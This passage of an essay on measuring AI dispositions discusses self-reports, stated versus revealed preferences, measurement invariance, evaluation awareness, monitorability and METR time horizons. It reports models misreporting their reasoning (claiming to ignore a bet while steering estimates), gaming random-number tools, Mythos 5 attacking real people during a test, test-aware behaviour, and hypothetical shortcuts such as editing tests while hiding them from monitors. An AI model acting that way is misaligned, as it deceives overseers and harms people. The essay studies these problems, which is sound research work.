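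| Boldness (originality and confidence) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions matched the human ratings poorly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

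Noise in the human ratings explains some of the gap. If a set of ratings has reliability $r$, even a perfect measure of the trait can't be expected to correlate with the ratings above $\sqrt{r}$. For verbosity the reliability was 0.31, so the ceiling was about 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 is 71 percent of that. With only 25 models, though, the interval around 0.40 runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Noise can't explain the result for guardedness, because its human ratings were the most reliable of the five, with a ceiling of about 0.78, and the correlation was still slightly negative.

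Self-reported responsiveness also correlated more strongly with the AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with the human ratings (0.18). Contreras treats this result as suggestive because it rests on a single test that only just reached significance. If the result holds up, AI judges and AI self-reports may share a bias, and a developer who used one to validate the other would be too confident in both.

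### Values in the abstract and in a dilemma

Researchers can also compare a model's stated preferences with its choices in particular situations. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues did this in *Mind the Gap* (2026) for 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. To measure stated preferences, they asked each model which of two values it put first. To measure revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas, developed from questions such as whether it would lie to save a sick child, and counted which values its choices favoured. These choices revealed preferences only in a weak sense, because the dilemmas were fictional and the choices had no consequences.

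They then varied the answers that the models could give. When a model had to take a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between its two rankings differed widely between models. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, it was about 0.2. When the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. But when models could give neutral answers to the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them.

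When a model ranks two values equally, a forced choice between them may depend on something irrelevant, such as their order. Leaving out these choices would remove noise, which would explain the rise. The later fall is harder to interpret because some models gave neutral answers to almost all the dilemmas. If a model answered "depends" 95 percent of the time, its ranking of 16 values would be based on only 150 choices. The low correlations therefore don't show that these models act against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that many models have no clear ranking of values in such situations, and that a correlation based on the few remaining choices is unreliable.

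All three figures are correct for the procedures that produced them, but a developer would have to know which procedure resembles the agent's work. The 0.7 came from forcing the model to choose, which is similar to requiring an agent to act immediately. It may be a poor guide to what an agent will do when it can stop and ask its user.

Mahajan and colleagues also put a model's own stated ranking in its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the two rankings closer, and for Claude models it consistently moved them further apart. The lack of a reminder therefore can't fully explain the gap.

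Models also look more generous in one-off choices than in strategic games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave to a partner's payoff and to the environment, from one-off choices designed to measure preferences and from strategic games. Both weights were lower in the games. Models gave almost no weight to inequality in either setting.

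### Offering a model what it prefers

A model might work harder for an outcome it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models. The utilities fitted to these models predicted their held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94 percent. Each model wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition, and was told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of AI judges compared the entries without knowing which had been written for high-ranked outcomes and which for low-ranked ones.

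| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2 percent |
| Added request for a strong effort | 76.8 percent |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2 percent |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5 percent |

The 51.2 percent is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several explanations. Asking the models for effort improved their work, so they were not already doing their best. They also took the sponsor into account, since they wrote worse when it would fund something harmful. Larger gaps in utility made no difference, and neither did letting the models reason before writing the essays.

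Still, a professional translator might work equally hard for a charity she loves and one she finds dull. The models may likewise have preferences about who benefits but work equally hard because their training to be helpful outweighs those preferences.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated preferences were linked to some of their behaviour but not all of it. They asked five leading models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. In separate conversations, they asked the models which recipient a user should give to. The two rankings were almost identical, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice when they ranked the recipients low.

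Some of this agreement may come from the format of the questions, since both sets used pairs. When the researchers instead had models rank 36 of the recipients in a single list, the correlation with the preferences from pairs was 0.91 to 0.92. When models divided $100,000 among the 36, it was 0.80 to 0.91. So two different questions in the same format agreed slightly better than the same question in two formats. The comparison is rough because the numbers of recipients differed, but this is the pattern that Campbell and Fiske's last condition is meant to detect.

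Slama and colleagues next told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. For one model, the correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. A correlation measures how consistently two things rise together, so it can be high even when one of them barely changes. A second model showed a similar pattern, a third did slightly worse for recipients it preferred, and the other two showed no significant relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, none of the models showed an effect, although the researchers ran too few trials to detect a small one.

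### Where preferences do show up in behaviour

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on the other side. Value leakage occurs when a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes. In one experiment, a user asked for an accurate estimate of, for example, the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored the good cause about 90 percent of the time, whichever side of the threshold that required. GPT-5.6's estimates did so about 58 percent of the time. Claude models often wrote in their reasoning that they were ignoring the bet, while revising their estimates until the estimates crossed the threshold.

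This is clear evidence that the consequences affected the answers, but it doesn't compare two measures, because the researchers inferred the models' moral values partly from these same answers. In another experiment, which does compare two measures, they asked models to rate 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100 and, in separate conversations, to choose between two randomly selected activities for a group of friends. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82.

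Giving models a clock to use as a source of random numbers reduced the correlation to 0.53. Models sometimes read the time first and then chose a rule that made their preferred activity win. A tool that simulated a coin flip gave them less opportunity to do this, and the correlation with that tool was 0.14.

Betley and colleagues also checked whether the ratings measured something other than the model's own preference, since a model might pick hiking over a nightclub because it thinks hiking is better for the user. They asked models how good each activity would be for the user, then calculated how well each rating predicted the picks after accounting for the other. For GPT-5.5 with the clock, the figure was 0.35 for the model's own preference and −0.01 for the user's welfare. For Claude Opus 4.8 without tools, it was 0.14 for preference and 0.35 for welfare. The same behaviour may therefore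 reflect preference in one model and judgments about the user's welfare in another, and the researchers can't rule out the welfare explanation because the two ratings are so similar.

In an exploratory experiment, they told models to send bitcoin to various recipients using a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts before the model gave up. Models tended to try more times for recipients they had rated highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, the two lower correlations could be due to chance. If the effect is real, preferences sometimes affect effort, contrary to what Zhou and Ackerman found for writing.

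Most of these results could be explained by preferences acting mainly as tie-breakers. Preferences have large effects on random picks, donation advice and rough estimates, where the user can't easily call an answer wrong. They have little or no effect on reading questions with a correct answer, or on writing tasks where the model's instructions already specify what counts as good work. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the bitcoin experiment doesn't fit it well.

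Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, also found that some models' behaviour matched their stated preferences. They asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then put each in a virtual building with four rooms of letters to answer. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively. In some sessions the favourite room cost ten times as much to enter as the criticism room, and in others it paid a tenth as much as that room.

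| Model | Letters from favourite room, free choice | When it cost most | When it paid least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 43 percent | 36 percent | 33 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 percent | 28 percent | 25 percent |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26 percent | 27 percent | 19 percent |

A model with no preference would read about 25 percent of its letters in each room. Opus 4 kept favouring the topics it had named, even when other rooms paid more. Sonnet 4 favoured its named topics only when it could choose freely, and Sonnet 3.7 hardly favoured them at all. Each condition had ten sessions, and the two Sonnet models often got stuck in loops, so the smaller differences mean little.

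Tagliabue and Dung argue that if several independent measures agree under many conditions, the best explanation is that they measure the same thing. Campbell and Fiske's table relies on the same reasoning, but it works only if the measures are independent. Here, as with Wang and colleagues' leisure questions, a habit of writing about certain topics could explain both the stated interests and the choice of letters.

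### What disagreement means

When two measures disagree, one of them may be a bad instrument. Contreras's results for guardedness seem to fit this explanation, because human and AI judges agreed with each other but not with the self-reports. But the self-reports were also very stable from one run to the next, so they must measure something. Models may have learned one pattern for describing themselves and another for answering requests, much as a person can have sincere ideals and different habits. In that case, both measures work, but they measure different things and it is a mistake to give them the same name.

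There may also be no stable property to measure. Contreras asked models about the same traits in two formats, statements to rate and short scenarios with four options. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Because these two kinds of self-report disagree, "how guarded the model thinks it is" may not be a single property either.

Correlations between existing models can't easily separate these explanations. Researchers could instead train copies of one model to behave more guardedly, to different degrees, using examples that don't resemble any of the tests. They could train other copies only on statements in which the model describes itself as guarded. Then they would give every copy several tests of guarded behaviour, several kinds of self-report, and tests of an unrelated trait such as verbosity, which shouldn't change.

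| Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| Training on behaviour shifts all the behavioural tests, while self-reports change erratically after either kind of training | Self-report is a bad instrument |
| Training on behaviour shifts only the behavioural tests, and training on self-description shifts all the self-reports but not behaviour | Behaviour and self-description are separate properties |
| Each test shifts only after training on examples very similar to it | There is no general property of guardedness |

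As with planted objectives, success would show that the tests can detect guardedness that training has instilled, but it would not show that the original model's scores had measured guardedness.

Because preferences did not act as incentives, Slama and colleagues suggest testing models that have had different amounts of training to be helpful. If this training suppresses preferences that would otherwise affect a model's work, offering a preferred outcome should have more effect on models with less of the training. If the preferences are only associations learned from text, the amount of training should make little difference. A developer whose agent ranks staying on above being shut down would want to know which explanation is true, because a suppressed preference could reappear when the agent's instructions are unclear.

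## Checking whether a test measures the same thing in another model or setting

Suppose a questionnaire, a set of staged tasks and a probe all gave matching results for how strongly each of fifty models resists shutdown. A developer would then want to use them on a fifty-first model, or on one of the fifty in a new job. The tests would be useful there only if a given score still indicated the same amount of resistance. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance, and they usually check it when comparing groups of people, such as speakers of two languages, on one test.

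The seismologists' Nevada formula failed this check, because equal readings from the two countries meant unequal explosions.

### What has to stay the same

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a definition that Meredith published in 1993. Let $\theta$ be a respondent's level of the trait, $x$ its scores on the items and $g$ the group it belongs to. The test is invariant if

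$$F(x \mid \theta, g) = F(x \mid \theta)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores. In other words, once we know how much of the trait a respondent has, knowing its group should not help us predict its scores. The groups may still differ in the trait itself.

To check this, researchers often assume that the score on each item rises in a straight line with the trait:

$$x_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,\theta + \varepsilon_i$$

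The intercept $\tau_i$ is the expected score of a respondent whose trait is zero. The loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the score rises for each extra unit of the trait, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Researchers estimate these separately for each group, and the more of them that match across groups, the more they can compare between the groups.

| What is the same in both groups | What researchers can compare |
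|---|---|
| Which items reflect which trait | No numbers, only whether the trait appears in both groups |
| The loadings as well | Gaps between members of one group and gaps between members of the other |
| The intercepts as well | The groups' average levels of the trait |
| The amount of noise as well | How widely the scores spread in each group |

Suppose two laboratories each build many models, and all the models take the same test of resistance to shutdown. In the first laboratory, a model whose actual resistance is $\theta$ scores $1 + \theta$ on average. The second laboratory has trained its models to write that they are happy to be shut down, regardless of what they would do if someone tried. This training lowers their scores by 2 points, to $\theta - 1$. If both laboratories' models average 4 on the test, the average resistance is 3 in the first laboratory's models and 5 in the second's.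 A regulator who compared the scores would wrongly conclude that the two groups were equally resistant.

The training might instead have made the answers less sensitive to the trait, which would lower the loading.

| Models | Trait at a score of 4 | Trait at a score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory, $1 + \theta$ | 3 | 4 |
| Second laboratory with a lower intercept, $\theta - 1$ | 5 | 6 |
| Second laboratory with a lower loading, $1 + 0.5\,\theta$ | 6 | 8 |

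If only the intercept has changed, a one-point gap still means one unit of resistance in both families. If the loading has halved, the same gap means two units in the second family, so the regulator can't even compare one family's gaps with the other's.

A change in the intercepts can also be impossible to detect from the answers. Suppose training lowers the score on every item in proportion to its loading, by $\lambda_i c$. Then

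$$(\tau_i - \lambda_i c) + \lambda_i\,\theta = \tau_i + \lambda_i\,(\theta - c)$$

Models whose answers have shifted (the left side) produce exactly the same data as models that have less of the trait (the right side). Researchers can detect a shifted intercept only if some items shift differently from the others. They therefore have to assume that a few items, called anchors, have stayed the same, or check the scores against something outside the test, such as what the models do when someone tries to shut them down.

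### From people to models

Sühr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard personality questionnaire item that psychologists use to measure open-mindedness. It asks whether respondents are inventive and find clever ways to do things. Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 100 times and compared the loadings, which measure how strongly answers to an item are related to each trait, with published ones from 470 people. Among people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness and no more than 0.22 on any other trait. In GPT-4, it had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness and 0.24 on neuroticism. Squaring the loadings shows that open-mindedness explains 36 percent of the variation in people's answers to the item and 6 percent of the variation in GPT-4's.

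The loadings clearly differ, and it is doubtful whether the item belongs to open-mindedness at all in GPT-4. But the human loadings come from differences between people, and the GPT-4 loadings from random differences between runs of one model. Sühr and colleagues also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. They treated the runs as a population because treating each model as an individual requires a representative sample of models, and nobody has settled what that would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variations on a few originals. Meyer and colleagues did treat each model as an individual, and their 56 models also did not answer in the pattern that people do.

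Sühr and colleagues consider similar average scores weak evidence that models have humanlike personalities, though some researchers have drawn that conclusion from them. On a scale from 1 to 5, people's averages on the five traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 in one large reference sample, so a model that answered 3 to everything would score close to the average person.

Scores may not be comparable between two models either. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training that raised a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points would add about 176 correct answers in law but only about 30 in chemistry. Two models can therefore have the same total because one is more capable overall and the other had extra training in law. Similarly, a safety test made up mostly of blackmail scenarios would favour a model trained against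 blackmail.

### From one job to another

The same model may also be tested during different tasks. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* did this with five models, asking them to compare 15 countries in pairs on six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes, and two were factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. The models made their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no such task. The researchers repeated each comparison 20 times and ranked the countries in each setting.

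For one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, they also reworded the instructions while keeping the task the same. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which a country's rank changed significantly.

| What changed | Questions of taste | Factual questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 45.0 | 16.7 | 35.6 |
| Only the wording | 11.7 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

Rewording and translating the questions, as Mazeika and colleagues did, therefore doesn't show that a result will hold when the task changes. Most of the shifts were small, though. On questions of taste, changing the task moved a country by an average of about one place out of 15.

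The shifts also went in the same direction in all five models. Compared with its own average across settings, each model ranked poorer countries higher when writing a video script, and richer countries higher when asked the bare question with no task. The bare question, which researchers usually ask, is therefore not a neutral baseline.

The same researchers fitted utilities to the models' choices among 50 outcomes. The overall order barely depended on the task, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But when they calculated how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another, the highest estimate across the five settings was typically 2.47 times the lowest. Some of that gap would appear even if the task had no effect, because noise alone makes the estimates differ. Still, the order of some outcomes changed considerably. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6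 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other settings.

These results could mean that the model's preferences change between settings, or that the test relates to those preferences differently in each setting. For example, a model writing a Reddit post might choose what it expects Reddit's readers to like, while its own preferences, if it has any, stay the same. The researchers did not try to separate a change in preferences from a change in what the model thinks the user expects. In the equation for an item, the first would be a change in $\theta$ and the second a change in $\tau$, and the choices alone are not enough to tell which one changed.

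Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *GYROval*. They tested 20 models on scenarios with two reasonable options that reflect different cultural values, and scored each model by how often it chose one side. They varied the role the model played and the topic of the scenario. For 11 of the models, they also varied the language and the amount of randomness. The scores moved by more than 20 percent of the scale, but the models' ranking stayed much the same.

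If that holds for dangerous dispositions, a developer could still say which of two models is more inclined to deceive, but setting a limit would be much harder. With a limit of 0.6, a model could pass in one role with a score of 0.5 and fail in another with 0.7. The order of the models can also change between settings. In an exploratory experiment, *LLMs Contain Multitudes* had nine models write thousands of texts for different purposes and ranked the models by the emotions and personality traits in their writing. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.66, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (the same order in every setting). The models were so similar that small shifts could reorder them.

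### From an answer to an act

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask a model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that using the answers to predict an agent's behaviour requires two assumptions. The first, which they call scaffold-generalisation, is that the answers match what the model does once it has a scaffold. The second, situation-generalisation, is that the model's behaviour carries over to the real situations it will meet.

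To show how much changes with a scaffold, they imagine telling a model, in a single question, that it will be retired tomorrow and has access to the company's files, and asking whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent in that position would instead find an email about a new model among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement. Nobody would offer it the option of copying itself. It would have to build the plan from small steps that might each look harmless, and could adjust the plan as it saw the results. The scaffold might also prompt it to make plans and consult its notes, which a model answering a single question can't do.

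Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite studies in which models refused harmful requests in conversation but carried them out as agents. They also cite a study in which standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of their other evidence is about ability, such as a scaffold that raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7 percent to as much as 74 percent. This shows that scaffolds can greatly change what a model does, but not that they change its dispositions. The form of the answer can matter even without a scaffold. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of values in which models' questionnaire answers and free-text responses to situations had a median rank correlation of only 0.04.

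Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that scaffold-generalisation is still an open question. A useful form of it could hold even if models behave differently in chat and as agents. If every model misbehaved three times as often when acting as an agent as it did in chat, a developer could multiply the chat rate by three. But if the multiplier varied unpredictably from model to model, the chat rate would not reliably predict the agent rate. To find out whether it does vary this way, researchers would have to test many models both ways, and they can't cover every scaffold because customers build their own.

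An incident in July 2026 let researchers directly compare a model's answers with its actions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, when the model tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A developer relying on a questionnaire would have learned that the model understood the harm, and might have wrongly concluded that it would hold back.

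### From a test to real use

Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated people in the test. This is a mistaken form of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. The more common worry is that a model will recognise a real test and behave better than it otherwise would. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that leading models can already distinguish tests from real use very reliably, and that some reason about how to respond strategically.

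Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 cases of a test, but in 95 of them it considers that it might be in a test. Only the other five cases show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Its true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still be as high as 45 percent, since a model with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of behaving well in all five.

But a model can consider that something might be a test without believing that it is. If the model considers this just as often in real use, the test would be representative, so an evaluator also needs to know how often that happens.

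Anthropic took a narrower measurement of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 did so in 43 percent of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models.

The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, or even in which direction. The desirable property, which cheema calls evaluation invariance, is that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. A model could have this property even if it suspects a test every time, or lack it even if it rarely suspects one.

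One way to measure the effect is to change the model's suspicion while keeping the situation the same. The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this, and the model sometimes misbehaved more when its suspicion was weaker. However, it is hard to know whether the steering changed only the suspicion.

Developers can also watch a model in real use, often by having another model read its actions and reasoning. This monitor is a measuring instrument too, and it may work less well on newer models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used AISI's pre-release tests to track the properties that make such monitoring possible. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If a monitor caught nine in ten bad actions by last year's model but only five in ten by this year's, the number of alarms could fall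 even if the newer model took more bad actions.

### When training changes what a score means

Developers often train a model to score better on the measure they care about. Suppose they penalise high scores on a test of deception. In the equation for an item, training can lower the score by reducing the trait, which is what the developers want. It can also lower the intercept or the loading, so that an equally deceptive model gets a lower score. The penalty does not favour the first change over the other two.

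A hypothetical model takes shortcuts in 100 tasks, for example by editing a test instead of fixing the program, and discusses the shortcut in 90 of them in its written reasoning. Its developers then train it by penalising shortcuts, but they can detect only the ones it discusses. After training, it discusses shortcuts in 36 tasks, a fall of 60 percent, which looks like a large improvement.

But the model may also have learned to mention a smaller share of the shortcuts it takes. If it now leaves 40 percent of them unmentioned, up from 10 percent, it is still taking 60 shortcuts, a true fall of 40 percent. If it leaves 64 percent unmentioned, it is taking as many as before. Someone who could see only the written reasoning could not tell which had happened.

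The misaligned model that improved only in chat tests may be a real example, since its training consisted of conversations much like those tests. A developer can reduce the problem by keeping some measures out of training and checking whether they improve along with the measures used in training. The held-back measures must be different enough from the others, because if they are very similar, training can change what they measure too.

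### How much invariance is enough

Many psychologists would say that strict invariance is too demanding, because tests rarely meet it even across groups of people. When researchers compare countries, for example, some intercepts usually differ, perhaps because a translated word has a slightly different meaning. Sühr and colleagues accept that an item may work differently in different cultures. When this happens, researchers usually keep the test, identify the items that have changed, allow those to differ between groups, and use the others as anchors.

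Researchers can also calculate how much a failure distorts the comparison between groups. If one item in ten has an intercept half a point lower in one group and the other items are the same, that group's average score will be 0.05 points too low. If the groups' average scores differ by a whole point, the error hardly matters.

This is a good defence of a test with small, known faults. It helps less with language models, where a loading can fall from 0.60 to 0.25 and a change of role or topic can move scores by a fifth of the scale. Anchors are also harder to find for models. Psychologists can draw on decades of research into which items work in which groups of people, but a developer may not know which items a new round of training has affected, and the next version may come out before anyone finds out.

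All of these checks also need data from both groups. Suppose a developer plans to let an agent run a company's computers for a year with nobody reading the logs. To estimate the intercepts and loadings for that job, researchers would need to observe agents doing it and have some independent evidence of their dispositions. If nobody has ever run an agent that way, these data don't exist. A test that has worked in fifty other jobs might well work in this one, but data from those jobs can't show whether the new job differs in a way that matters. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two such possibilities among its limitations: relevant propensities might change suddenly as models get larger, and evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

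Before the seismologists had measured any explosion at a Soviet site, they understood why hot rock weakens seismic waves, so they had a reason to expect their formula to fail and could estimate by how much. Nobody has a comparable theory of what changes the relation between a model's test scores and its dispositions. A developer can still gather evidence by testing the agent in gradually longer and less supervised jobs. It is harder to get data on what the agent does when it is sure that nobody will ever check, because researchers have to deceive the agent to create that situation, and a model that has read about such experiments may not believe them.

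## Extending a scale beyond the range where it was tested

Temperature scales once ended where thermometers froze, boiled or melted, but scientists extended them. They also learned that an instrument can keep giving readings after it stops working. On an expedition to Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin saw the mercury in a thermometer fall to −120 degrees Fahrenheit. The mercury had frozen, as NYU's notes explain, but Gmelin trusted the reading because he thought a thermometer, unlike the senses, could not be wrong.

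In the winter of 1781, Thomas Hutchins measured mercury's freezing point as −40 degrees (the same in Fahrenheit and Celsius), but he used a mercury thermometer. In 1837, Claude Pouillet checked the figure with instruments that worked on other principles. A thermocouple, which measures temperature from the electric current across a heated junction of two metals, gave −40.5 °C. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that. In a colder paste, the thermocouple also agreed with an air thermometer.

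### Wedgwood's clay

Extending the scale upwards was harder. Mercury boils at 357 °C, far below the temperature of a potter's kiln. In 1782, the English potter Josiah Wedgwood proposed measuring heat by how much clay shrinks when fired. According to the Royal Society's *Degrees Wedgwood* (2023), an unheated piece of clay fitted the widest gap of a brass gauge, and this position counted as zero. Pieces that shrank more in the kiln fitted narrower parts of the gauge.

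Wedgwood converted his degrees to Fahrenheit using the expansion of a piece of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He concluded that his zero was 1077 °F and that each of his degrees equaled 130 Fahrenheit degrees. NYU's notes reproduce Chang's comparison of the resulting melting points with those from other methods, all in °F.

| Metal | Clay, Wedgwood's conversion | Clay, later conversion | Other methods | Current value |
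|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | 4717 | 1893 | 1000 to 2233 | 1763 |
| Gold | 5237 | 2518 | 1301 to 2590 | 1948 |
| Copper | 4587 | 2205 | 1450 to 2548 | 1984 |
| Cast iron | 17,977 | 8696 | 1601 to 3479 | 2100 to 2190 |

Wedgwood's figure for the melting point of cast iron is higher than the temperature of the sun's surface. The later conversion brought silver close to its current value but left cast iron about four times too high. No single conversion could have corrected both, because the clay did not shrink evenly. By current values, one of Wedgwood's degrees equaled about 28 Fahrenheit degrees between red heat and the melting point of gold, but only about 2 between the melting points of gold and cast iron. No one could have detected this with the silver, because it melts at 28 on a clay scale that ran past 170.

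Serious doubts about the clay emerged only after Wedgwood's death in 1795, according to Chemistry World's *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace*. Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau proposed a platinum rod that moved a pointer as it expanded, but nobody knew whether platinum expands evenly at such temperatures. Others timed how long a hot object took to cool, which required assuming a law of cooling. They also plunged hot objects into ice or water and measured how much ice melted or how much the water warmed, assuming that an object gives up the same amount of heat for every degree it cools. Air thermometers made of gold or platinum could survive a furnace, but Regnault's evidence for air came only in the 1840s and stopped at about 340 °C.

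Chang judges that each rival standard was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that "their main strength was in their agreement with each other". They agreed only loosely, since their figures for gold differed by a factor of two. But Wedgwood's figure was twice the highest of these, which was enough to count against the clay without showing which of the others was right. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) points out that even with better instruments, someone has to judge when the results have converged enough.

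Chang sets two conditions for extending a scale. Where the old and new methods both work, they should give consistent results. The new method should also fit whatever people already know about the new range. The clay failed this second condition too, because it put copper's melting point below gold's, and anyone who slowly heated both metals in one furnace could have seen the gold melt first. Where the old method doesn't work, the remaining check is whether several new methods agree.

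### The length of task a model can complete

Among measurements of AI, the closest to meeting these conditions is a measure of capability. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If $p$ is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people $t$ minutes, the curve is

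$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the numbers that fit the agent's results best. The two sides are zero when $p$ is one half, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. With $\alpha = 4.2$ and $\beta = 0.6$, it is $2^7$ minutes, or a little over two hours. The same agent would complete a task four times as long about 23 percent of the time.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March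 2025.

The unit is the time a task takes people, so it stays the same when the models change, but it is hard to apply to very long tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous set of tasks. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set contained few very long tasks and that METR had guessed the human times for those more often than for shorter ones. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates too, according to Faisal. It also includes a few tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing an evaluation that METR could use, and success on these cannot be checked automatically.

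METR has also had to connect one set of tasks to another. It expanded its original set in January 2026, and the new version overlapped heavily with the old one. Even so, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The long-run doubling time remained 196 days.

Other checks have also found that people can estimate how fast the horizon is growing with more confidence than how long it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's idea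 to a different benchmark and got horizons of 24 minutes for GPT-4 and 37.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, while METR's method gives about 4 minutes and 12 hours. Both pairs of figures imply a doubling time of between four and five months.

Like a degree on Wedgwood's scale, an hour on this one may not mean the same thing everywhere. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time humans need rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale like Celsius, on which every unit is the same amount of change.

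Extrapolating to ordinary work is even riskier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam could find this gap because both sets of figures were in human working time.

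### Putting two tests on one scale

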